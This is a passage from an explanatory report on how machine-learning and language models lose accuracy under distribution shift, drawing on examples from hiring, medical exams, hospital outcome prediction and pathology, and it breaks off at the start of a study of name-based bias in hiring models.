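Here p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the frequencies of input x in the target and the source. This is called importance weighting. Suppose a test set from the old pool in the opening example has 1,000 résumés. The model makes 18 errors on the 900 familiar ones and 20 on the 100 unfamiliar ones. In the new pool, familiar résumés have a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and unfamiliar ones a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted error rate is

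(18 × 0.44 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 ≈ 12.8%

which is the right answer for the new pool, obtained without a single new label. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that the model fits the common cases in the target more closely.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few examples have large weights. If only 1 per cent of the old pool had been unfamiliar, the test set would have contained about ten such résumés, each with a weight of 60. One error would add 6 percentage points to the estimate, and three would add 18. Either number of errors could easily occur by chance.

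If the old pool contains none of the unfamiliar résumés, p_S(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes coverage in the assumption, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. A bigger sample from the old pool would not help, because even a million résumés from American programmers would provide no errors on Polish nurses' résumés to reweight.

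Reweighting can make a model worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available to the developer, but reweighting greatly improves the result for one task and badly damages it for the other. According to a later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large samples.

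The developer also needs to know which type of shift has occurred, because the correct weight under label shift is p_T(y) / p_S(y), which depends on the answer instead of the input. Suppose the earlier job-board model, which passed 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, works by passing everyone who has a certain certificate.

Now suppose the pass rate falls from 50 to 26 per cent. Under label shift, as in that example, fewer than a third of those who pass are qualified. Under covariate shift, fewer people have the certificate but it predicts qualification as well as before, so 80 per cent of those who pass are qualified. The employer sees the same résumés and the same decisions in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the inputs follow two overlapping bell curves, one for each answer. When the balance between the curves changes,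 every classifier has a different overall error rate under covariate shift than under label shift.

### Two worlds with the same data

The certificate example is one case of a more general limit, which a simple construction proves. Take any model that answers yes or no, and any set of new inputs without labels. Suppose the model's answers to these inputs are all right in world A and all wrong in world B. The training data, test data, new inputs, model outputs and confidence scores are the same in both worlds.

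A monitor is any procedure that takes this information and returns a verdict. The information is the same in both worlds, so the verdict is too (or, if the monitor uses random numbers, the probability of each verdict). But the model is always right in world A and always wrong in world B, so a monitor that reports no problem is mistaken in world B, and one that raises an alarm is mistaken in world A. If the monitor estimates accuracy instead, its estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two worlds.

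The argument also holds in less extreme cases than World B, where the answers differ for only some inputs. Two employers might receive identical applications for the "data analyst" post described earlier, although only the second has changed what the job involves and it has not updated its advert. The model may be right about every applicant at the first firm and wrong about 30 per cent of them at the second, and no one could tell from the applications or the scores which firm is which.

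Garg and colleagues prove that even someone with perfect knowledge of the labelled source and the target inputs can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target only if further assumptions, such as label shift or covariate shift with full coverage, leave exactly one possibility for the right answers there. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model. In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) concludes that, without labels, software can detect changes in the inputs but not concept shift.

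One objection is that the proof does not account for how likely world B is. An employer who knows that the job has not changed can reasonably dismiss world B, and methods that estimate accuracy without labels can do well on ordinary test collections. Garg and colleagues built one that was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, while accepting that it must fail on some shifts. Monitoring can therefore still be useful, but the theorem means that the reasons to trust a monitor have to come from outside the unlabelled data, for example from a hiring manager who knows what the job involves.

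Conversely, an obvious shift may do no harm. Suppose a job board moves all its applicants to a new page template. A classifier trained to tell old résumés from new ones could do so perfectly from the layout, so an alarm based on the layout would report the largest possible shift. But if the screening model receives only the extracted text, and the new template leaves that text unchanged, the model's scores and errors stay the same.

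### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The discussion so far has held the model fixed and changed the setting, but the model that training produces can also vary. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar error on a test set drawn from the training population. The developer gets one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the test score gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

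They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30 per cent with the first pair and under 5 per cent with the second.

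To look for the same problem in larger models, the researchers then trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same method, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point and the order of training. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 models was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

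The variation between the 50 models indicates that the training data left some behaviour undetermined, because if the data had taught a wrong pattern, all the models should have failed in much the same way. The data did constrain other behaviour, since the standard deviation across models was only 0.3 points on brightened photographs and 0.2 on a separate collection of objects in unusual positions.

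D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The finished models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and those of people. The researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and compared these associations with the actual share of women in each occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. An employer who picked one of these models by test score to help with hiring could have ended up with one that relied heavily on gender stereotypes or one that relied on them much less.

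Choosing the model with the best test score may not help much either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data and performed about equally well on British participants. The rank correlation between a model's performance on that group and on other participants was just 0.135. They recommend testing directly for the behaviour that a particular use requires. By the same reasoning, a customer should repeat those tests when a vendor retrains its model, even if the vendor's main reported score has not changed.

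### Why confidence can stay high

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, but it may not drop when an input is unfamiliar, even though a buyer might expect it to. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibration, like accuracy, holds for a particular population of inputs and may not hold for another.

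A small model shows how confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an employer trains a screener on applicants with up to ten years' experience, and the result is

confidence in "suitable" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.8 × (years − 5)

An applicant with five years' experience gets 50 per cent, and one with eight years gets about 92 per cent. An applicant with 30 years gets more than 99.9999 per cent, although the training data contained nobody like her. The formula takes into account how far an applicant is from the five-year cut-off, but not how far she is from the training examples. If very experienced people tend to leave this job within months, the model will be most confident about the applicants it most often gets wrong. Large classifiers commonly use a version of the same formula to turn their internal scores into confidences, though their scores depend on the inputs in more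 complicated ways.

Training does not correct a model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because the training loss includes only training examples. Two models that give the same outputs on all of those examples have the same loss, even if one is 99 per cent confident on unfamiliar inputs and the other is 50 per cent confident. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs can therefore be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Garg and colleagues report that calibration on the source data seldom carries over to a new setting.

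Under concept shift, a model that computes its confidence from the input alone gives an input the same confidence even if the right answer has changed. In the two-worlds construction, a model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to every answer is underconfident in world A and badly overconfident in world B.

The probability a language model assigns to each word measures how likely that word is to come next in the text, not how likely a claim is to be true. Three correct phrasings of an answer may split the probability among them, while a common misconception with one standard wording gets a high probability. If a user asks the model to rate its own confidence, as in the audit of Apple's model, the rating is just more generated text.

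Confidence can still be useful, because it often falls on unfamiliar inputs, and many methods for detecting such inputs rely on that. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models can also lower confidence where the models disagree. But a customer who rents access to one large model usually has no independently trained copies to compare.

### Assumptions that fit language models poorly

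Importance weighting requires knowing how often each input occurs in the source. For a commercial language model, the natural source would be its training text. Providers usually don't disclose that text, so customers can't calculate the weights. The bound partly avoids this problem because it holds for every model in the family, however the developer trained it. An employer can therefore treat its own labelled test set as the source, and then only has to compare the résumés in that set with those that arrive later.

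Even then, the bound is of little use for a large model. The full version adds a correction for estimating the distance from a limited number of inputs:

4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The term v is the "VC dimension", which measures how flexible the family of models is by the largest number of inputs it could label in every possible way. If v is 10, m is 100,000 and δ is 5 per cent, the correction is about 20 percentage points. If v and m are both a million, the correction is more than 2,000 percentage points, although no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so a bound of this kind gives their users no information.

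The bound is also difficult to apply to open-ended tasks, because it assumes that each input has a yes or no answer, while a job interview has many acceptable summaries. Before calculating an error rate, someone has to decide whether leaving out the candidate's notice period counts as an error. Two customers with different rules would calculate different values of λ for the same model and interviews.

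Instructions can let one language model serve employers with conflicting requirements. Suppose one firm requires a degree and another does not. A model that receives only the résumé cannot be right for both, so λ is large. A language model that also receives each firm's policy in the prompt could be. But the prompts now differ, so the distance between the two firms' inputs may be as large as possible, and the bound is still useless even though the model may work well. Prompts also help only with differences the employer can describe, so they can't supply the criteria for a firm that doesn't know what separates its good nurses from its poor ones.

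"Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for a model trained on much of the web. If broad training leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar, a general-purpose model may make fewer errors overall than a dedicated one. Suppose a dedicated model errs on 1 per cent of familiar inputs and a general-purpose model on 4 per cent, and both err on 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 30 per cent of an employer's applicants are unfamiliar to the dedicated model but only 5 per cent are unfamiliar to the general-purpose model, the dedicated model errs on 6.7 per cent of applicants and the general-purpose model on 4.8 per cent. If the developer had trained the dedicated model on this employer's own applicants, so that only 5 per cent were unfamiliar to it too, its error rate would be about 2 per cent.

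## Experiments on accuracy outside the training data

The comparison above of dedicated and general-purpose models used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers change a model's inputs, the wording of its instructions or its task, keep everything else as constant as they can, and score the answers against known labels. Many early experiments of this kind used image classifiers.

### New photographs for old classifiers

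ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Because everyone used the same test photographs, developers could have tuned their models to that test set over many attempts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They kept the classifiers and categories the same and changed only the photographs.

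Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 lower for CIFAR-10. If excessive tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop, the highest-scoring models would probably have lost some of their lead. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Even a careful attempt to copy the original data therefore produced a noticeable shift, and a company that moves a model to new customers or cameras doesn't try to match the original data.

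Later benchmarks used shifts from real applications. The WILDS benchmark (2021), for example, includes tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. In the same year, John Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar and shifted data often rises together. A better score on familiar data therefore helps a buyer choose between models, though it doesn't show how much accuracy each will lose. It may not help when the models' scores are almost equal, as they were for the 50 classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues, whose ordinary test scores barely predicted accuracy on pixelated images.

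CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, lost less accuracy under distribution shift than classifiers that did equally well on ImageNet. This result became influential evidence that broad training makes a model robust, meaning that its accuracy falls little when the data change.

### How further training can damage a model

Fine-tuning can undo some of that robustness. Ananya Kumar and colleagues explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They divide a neural network into a body, which turns an input into features (numbers that summarise it), and a final layer called the head, which turns those features into an answer. A developer who adapts the network to a new task usually needs a new head. One method, linear probing, trains only the head and leaves the body unchanged. Full fine-tuning trains both at once.

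An invented network with three adjustable numbers shows the difference. Let an image from hospital A be the pair (1, 0) and an image from hospital B the pair (0, 1). For an image (x₁, x₂), the body computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v:

output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The correct output is 2 for both images. Broad training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so both images have the same feature, as they should. The new head starts with v = 0, and the developer has labels only from hospital A.

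Linear probing raises v from 0 to 2 and changes nothing else. The output is then right for both hospitals. Full fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. The output for hospital A starts at 0, which is too low, so training raises v.
2. Once v is above 0, a larger b₁ would also bring the output closer to 2, so training raises b₁ too.
3. Training never changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every training image.
4. Training stops when v · b₁ = 2. If the steps are very small, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. The final values are therefore v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60.
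5. For hospital B, the output is v · b₂ ≈ 1.25, although the right answer is still 2.

Both methods score perfectly on hospital A's images, so testing on more of those images would not reveal the damage. In a real network, fine-tuning likewise changes the features of examples like the training data more than those of unfamiliar examples, and the head adjusts to the changed features. This distortion occurs even when the training steps are infinitesimally small.

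*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* proposes training the head alone first, then fine-tuning the whole network. The head is then nearly right before the body starts to change, so little error is left to distort the features. (In the invented example, v would already be 2 and nothing would change.) In the paper's experiments, this gave better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Linear probing alone can't improve features that suit the new task badly. Fine-tuning did worse than linear probing mainly where the shift was large, so a developer who expects only familiar inputs may reasonably prefer fine-tuning.

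### Rewording the instructions

An organisation that only writes prompts avoids this damage, but the model's accuracy may depend on how the prompts are worded. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, measured this by rewording the instructions for each task while keeping the questions and the right answers the same. A language model generated the rewordings, and people who checked them accepted 2,186 of 2,429 as correct on one benchmark and 2,209 of 2,615 on another.

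The full study in *State of What Art?* covered 20 language models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases. Different instructions led to very different scores and changed how the models ranked. Rewordings that people wrote had a similar effect. A vendor could therefore report a score that is accurate for one prompt but a poor guide to how the model will perform with a customer's prompt.

Newer experiments suggest that the sensitivity persists, although its size varies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and tested 34 models. Accuracy usually fell, and only a small fraction of the models remained stable, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. In *Brittlebench* (2026), by contrast, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63 per cent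 of cases.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If two of the six models are nearly equal in quality and swap places, the ranking changes even if the other four stay put. A group of 34 models that includes some very weak ones can keep much the same overall order despite many such swaps. Still, some of the prompt changes in *Brittlebench* were trivial, including the one that disturbed the rankings most, which added quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt. When the prompt contained no worked examples, this change gave rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. With worked examples, the lowest correlation was 0.73.

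Typing errors are a more realistic change, since customers and patients make them all the time. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated keyboard slips to test questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model answered about 91 per cent of the clean questions correctly. In its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, the typing errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop of any leading system in the comparison. The samples were small, at 100 questions. Accuracy fell most on school maths problems and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage, perhaps partly because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right.

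Many companies also use one language model to grade another's output, and the grader needs a prompt too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grader's instructions and checked whether the ranking of the graded systems changed. When the grader judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, the average agreement between two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was only 0.18. If there are no ties, this means two wordings put a given pair of systems in the same order about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the grader judged the quality of conversations, the ranking never changed. Surprisingly, the more objective task was less stable, which makes it hard to guess in advance which uses are safe.

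Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar jobs, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Choosing different prompts could put any of the six first, including models that came last with the standard prompt. This makes published rankings less reliable, but an organisation with its own labelled examples can try many prompts on them and keep a good one, provided it saves some examples for a final test.

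### Medical exams with altered answers

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on narrow applications, because researchers can use both exam questions with agreed answers and hospital records of what happened to patients. General-purpose models do very well on the exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Their scores ranged from 95.6 per cent for Grok-4 to 97.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

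*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) recounts that when language models were small, developers gained an advantage by training them on medical text. But larger general-purpose models then did much better on medical questions without that training.

Some of these results hold when the questions are changed. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* shuffled the answer options at random, so that a model could not rely on remembering that the answer was "C". All five models still averaged more than 80 per cent, which the paper describes as comparable to human experts.

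A harsher change produced much larger losses. Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the questions, leaving 68 in which this was the only correct choice. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one about a newborn whose foot turned inwards. The condition usually corrects itself, so the right answer had been "Reassurance". The description of the patient and the wrong options stayed the same.

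All six models lost accuracy. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, the drop ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to 38.2 points for Llama 3.3. On 68 questions, those drops equal net losses of 6 and 26 correct answers. Chance might partly explain the smallest drop but could not plausibly explain the largest.

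Bedi and colleagues took the results as a sign that the models match familiar patterns rather than reason about the patient. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that models tend to avoid choosing "none". *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, made the same replacement on general benchmarks and found the same kind of loss. It also tried replacing a wrong answer with "None of these", and on all but one benchmark most models did slightly better. A tendency to avoid that option would explain both results, since a model would lose accuracy when the option is right and gain accuracy when it is wrong because fewer answers would be left to choose between.

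The altered questions may also be harder for people, since they require ruling out every listed answer instead of recognising a good one. Doctors' scores on both versions would help show how much of the drop is specific to language models. The six models are no longer recent, so newer ones may well do better.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* tested models on classifying images of the inside of the bladder, where the right answer was sometimes "none of the above". Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that answer in only 9.5 to 27.3 per cent of the cases where it was right. OpenAI's o3 did so in 45.5 per cent, and in 63.6 per cent when the prompt included examples. MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, did so in 13.6 per cent without examples and in none with them. If a clinic gave a model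 with this weakness a fixed list of diagnoses, it would often get a confident choice from the list when the patient had something else, even if the model's medical knowledge were sound.

Training a model to reason through verifiable chains of facts may reduce some of this sensitivity. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a medical model trained this way. When its developers shuffled the wrong options, its accuracy fell only from 83.6 to 82.5 per cent. They contrast this with drops of 4 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under similar changes, but those figures come from another group's tests, so the comparison is loose.

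### Predicting what happens to hospital patients

Hospitals want predictions about events that no textbook records, such as whether a particular patient will return within a month. Exam questions are different because they contain the information needed to answer them, and textbooks explain the reasoning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested language models on five prediction tasks at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, how many chronic illnesses a patient had, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

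The researchers also trained their own family of models, Lang1, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the group's clinical notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on notes with known outcomes. In the updated version of the study (2026), Jiang and colleagues tested the models on notes from 2024, later than all the training data. They used AUROC, which for readmission is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

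| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the task | Mean AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Yes, a small part of the model | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

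These results could reflect unfamiliar inputs, because most general-purpose models have seen few real clinical notes. They could also reflect task mismatch, because learning to predict the next word does not teach a model to predict readmissions. Lang1 can help separate these explanations because its developers trained it on a vast number of notes from the same hospitals before fine-tuning it. Jiang and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, it was still close to chance, with an AUROC of 48 per cent for readmission and 43 per cent for insurance refusals. Fine-tuning on the outcomes raised these to 77 and 87 per cent, so familiarity with the notes was not enough without training on the prediction tasks.

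Familiarity did help once the models were fine-tuned. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as Lang1-1B and had the same kind of fine-tuning, but its mean AUROC was almost 13 points lower. On average, it did no better than DeepSeek R1, which was not fine-tuned but was hundreds of times larger.

Fine-tuning Lang1 on one task could make it worse at another. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it only on insurance refusals, its AUROC for deaths fell from 56 to 30 per cent. This means that when one patient who died was paired with one who survived, the model gave the survivor the higher risk score in 70 per cent of pairs. Fine-tuning only on readmissions, however, also improved its performance on the other four tasks. Fine-tuning on all five tasks together avoided the loss of accuracy, and the resulting model scored within a point of the separately fine-tuned models on every task.

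Predicting deaths was the only task on which a general-purpose model did nearly as well as Lang1. DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2 per cent without fine-tuning, compared with 95.9 per cent for Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports describe the signs of approaching death much as clinical notes do, so a model could learn them from the web. Insurers' reasons for refusing claims appear on the web much less often.

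The study also tested a change of hospital. On readmission records from a hospital in Boston, the version of Lang1-1B fine-tuned in New York had an AUROC of 66.4 per cent, about 10 points lower than in New York. Fine-tuning the model on the Boston records instead gave 67.7 per cent, only 1.3 points higher. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the Boston task being harder or having fewer labelled examples, rather than from distribution shift. Llama 3.2 1B did better in Boston after fine-tuning on the New York data, which contained many more examples, than after fine-tuning on the Boston data.

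There are reasons to be cautious about the overall ranking. The researchers were comparing their own model with its rivals, and it had an advantage because it was trained on notes from the hospital group that supplied the test. They had no access to GPT-4o's internal probabilities, so they estimated each one by asking the question 10 times and counting the answers. This coarse measure may have understated how well GPT-4o can rank patients. They fine-tuned only a small part of the 70-billion-parameter model because of limited memory. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have also had several generations of successors.

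Newer models still appear to need help with this kind of task. *EHR-RAG* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others, on predictions from long patient records. It added software that searches a record for relevant entries and passes them to the model. On all four tasks, this worked better than giving the model the record directly, but the results were still modest. The system was 74 per cent accurate at predicting whether a patient would have a long stay. On readmissions, it scored 61 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to patients who returned and patients who did not. The data and measures differ from those in the New York study, so these results don't show whether newer general-purpose models would match Lang1.

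A hospital may be able to afford its own model. Jiang and colleagues report that training Lang1-1B would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, excluding staff, which is close to the $200,000 assumed for a dedicated hiring model in the earlier example. The hospital can also eventually check the model's predictions against which patients return to its wards, whereas an employer doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

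### Pathology models and the hospital's trace

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists several reasons besides disease that the images can differ between hospitals, including staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory procedures. Pathology foundation models turn the images into features, and other developers train small classifiers on those features to detect, for instance, a particular cancer. The foundation models are general-purpose only within pathology, but their developers hope they will work in hospitals that supplied none of the training images.

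*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), by Edwin de Jong and colleagues, tested ten pathology foundation models. The researchers measured whether images that a model represented as similar tended to share a tissue or cancer type, or only a hospital. They combined the results into an index that is above 1 when biology affects the representations more than the hospital does. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the features of the other nine models were enough to identify the hospital with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

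A trace of the hospital is harmful only when it is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. If most images of one cancer came from hospital A, a classifier could treat hospital A's staining as evidence of that cancer. A random test split would not reveal this. As one would expect, De Jong and colleagues found that when classifiers got the cancer type wrong, it was specifically because they confused the images with those of other cancers from the same hospital.

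More training data may reduce the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes an analysis of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, who used a different scoring scale. Robustness ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that the extra data made them more robust. Kömen and colleagues also tried standardising stain colours and removing differences between hospitals from the features, but performance still dropped from one hospital to another even with both corrections.

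### What broad training can supply

Supporters of general-purpose models argue that broad training makes a model robust because it leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. CLIP, the exam scores and the correlation among pathology models fit this view. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a 2026 review, attributes pathology models' performance across scanners, stains and institutions to extensive training, but cautions that most of the evidence is retrospective and little of it shows a clinical benefit.

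Critics reply that broad training does not replace testing and adapting a model on the target task. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that the pursuit of large general-purpose models is fundamentally misaligned with the risks of biomedical work. *Position* is a position paper rather than an experiment, but the New York results strongly support the critics' milder claim.

Much of this disagreement depends on which mismatch a model faces. Broad training can help with unfamiliar inputs because it can expose a model to many stains, spellings and writing styles. It can also teach relationships that people have written about at length, such as the signs that a patient is dying. It helps much less when the answers exist only in one organisation's records, or the organisation has its own standard for a right answer. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* treats the two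 approaches as complementary in pathology. It says models trained on images from many hospitals should be more robust to differences in stains and scanners, but notes that an independent benchmark still found appreciable differences in performance between sites.

A model specialised in a broad field can also be poorly adapted to a particular task. MedGemma did worse than o3 on the bladder images despite its medical training. In New York, Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1-1B with a Llama model further trained on published biomedical text. When each was fine-tuned on only 100 labelled examples, Lang1-1B scored 17.9 points higher. Several models with high scores on medical exams also did badly on the hospital tasks. A buyer of a model labelled "medical" still needs to know which medical texts its developers used and what they trained it to predict.

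### When nobody knows what is unfamiliar

Recht and colleagues knew which photographs the ImageNet classifiers were trained on. Researchers usually can't check what commercial language models were trained on. Even for Llama, whose parameters are public, Jiang and colleagues could describe the training text only as an "unnamed public mix". A test may therefore contain material the model was trained on, in which case the score will overstate how well the model handles new cases.

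Medical exam questions are especially likely to appear in training data because publishers and students put them online. The 2019 Japanese exam had been available for years before developers trained the models tested on it. Comparing scores on older exams with scores on exams held after training ended would give some indication of how much memorisation contributed, but a difference could also mean that one exam was harder. The drop in scores on the altered MedQA questions is also ambiguous. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer would do worse once that option was removed, but so would a model that generally tended to avoid "none". Without the training text, it is difficult to tell how much of the drop each explains.

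A model can also appear robust to a shift because its training data included similar examples that evaluators don't know about. The web contains drawings, sketches and badly lit photographs, so images that are rare in ImageNet may have been common in CLIP's training data. If so, CLIP's smaller drops in accuracy would reflect the breadth of that data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar images. This matters little to users whose images resemble those on the web, but a factory that photographs its own machine parts with a special camera can't count on the same robustness.

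*Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* points out that many pathology models were trained on the same public archive, TCGA, or on one institution's private collection. Researchers who then test a model on images from the same source may mistake its familiarity with that source for robustness. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* avoided this by using only external datasets that did not overlap with the training data.

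Using recent private records also makes it less likely that a language model is tested on cases from its training data. Notes from 2024 that never left a hospital are very unlikely to be in DeepSeek R1's training text, so its score on them is better evidence of how it will perform on new patients than its score on a published exam. Any organisation with recent, unpublished cases and verified answers can run the same kind of test.

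## Tests of general-purpose models in hiring

Employers don't find out how well the applicants they reject would have done the job, so most experiments on hiring models rely on comparisons that don't require this information. Researchers submit two applications that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's name, and compare the results.

### What a paired test can show

Economists used paired applications to study human recruiters before anyone tried them on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) trace the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported that those with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108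 large US firms.

If two applications are alike in everything that matters for the job, the right decision is the same for both. A model that accepts one and rejects the other has therefore made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows which decision was wrong. Suppose a researcher submits N pairs and the model gives different answers within D of them. Then at least D of its 2N decisions are wrong. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule this out, because the researcher adds an assumption from outside the data, namely that a name has no bearing on the job. (If an applicant is on the borderline and the employer would be happy with either decision, "inconsistent" is a fairer word than "wrong".)

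The test finds only mistakes of this kind, so a screener that rated everyone 7 out of 10 would pass. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports a similar problem from an audit of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, in which several models that looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster also cites a comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues in which a specialised hiring model was more accurate than several off-the-shelf language models and gave more equitable recommendations. The specialised model was proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison.

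A paired test, in which a model scores two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, doesn't measure what happens in actual hiring. An employer may use a different prompt, set a cut-off that both applications clear, or let a recruiter overrule the model. Real groups of applicants also differ in more than their names. If women have more career gaps than men and a model marks applicants down for gaps, the test will miss the effect.

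To detect distribution shift, researchers have to test the same pairs of names under two sets of conditions, because a difference in how a model treats two names, like any other bias, is not by itself evidence of a shift.

### Gaps that change with the model

In an early study of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of résumés for the best matches. According to Webster, the results favoured résumés with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85 per cent of tests, and the bias was most extreme for Black men. This figure is the share of tests that favoured white-associated names, not the size of the advantage, so it can't be compared with a gap in callback rates.

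Gao and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. They prompted each model to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

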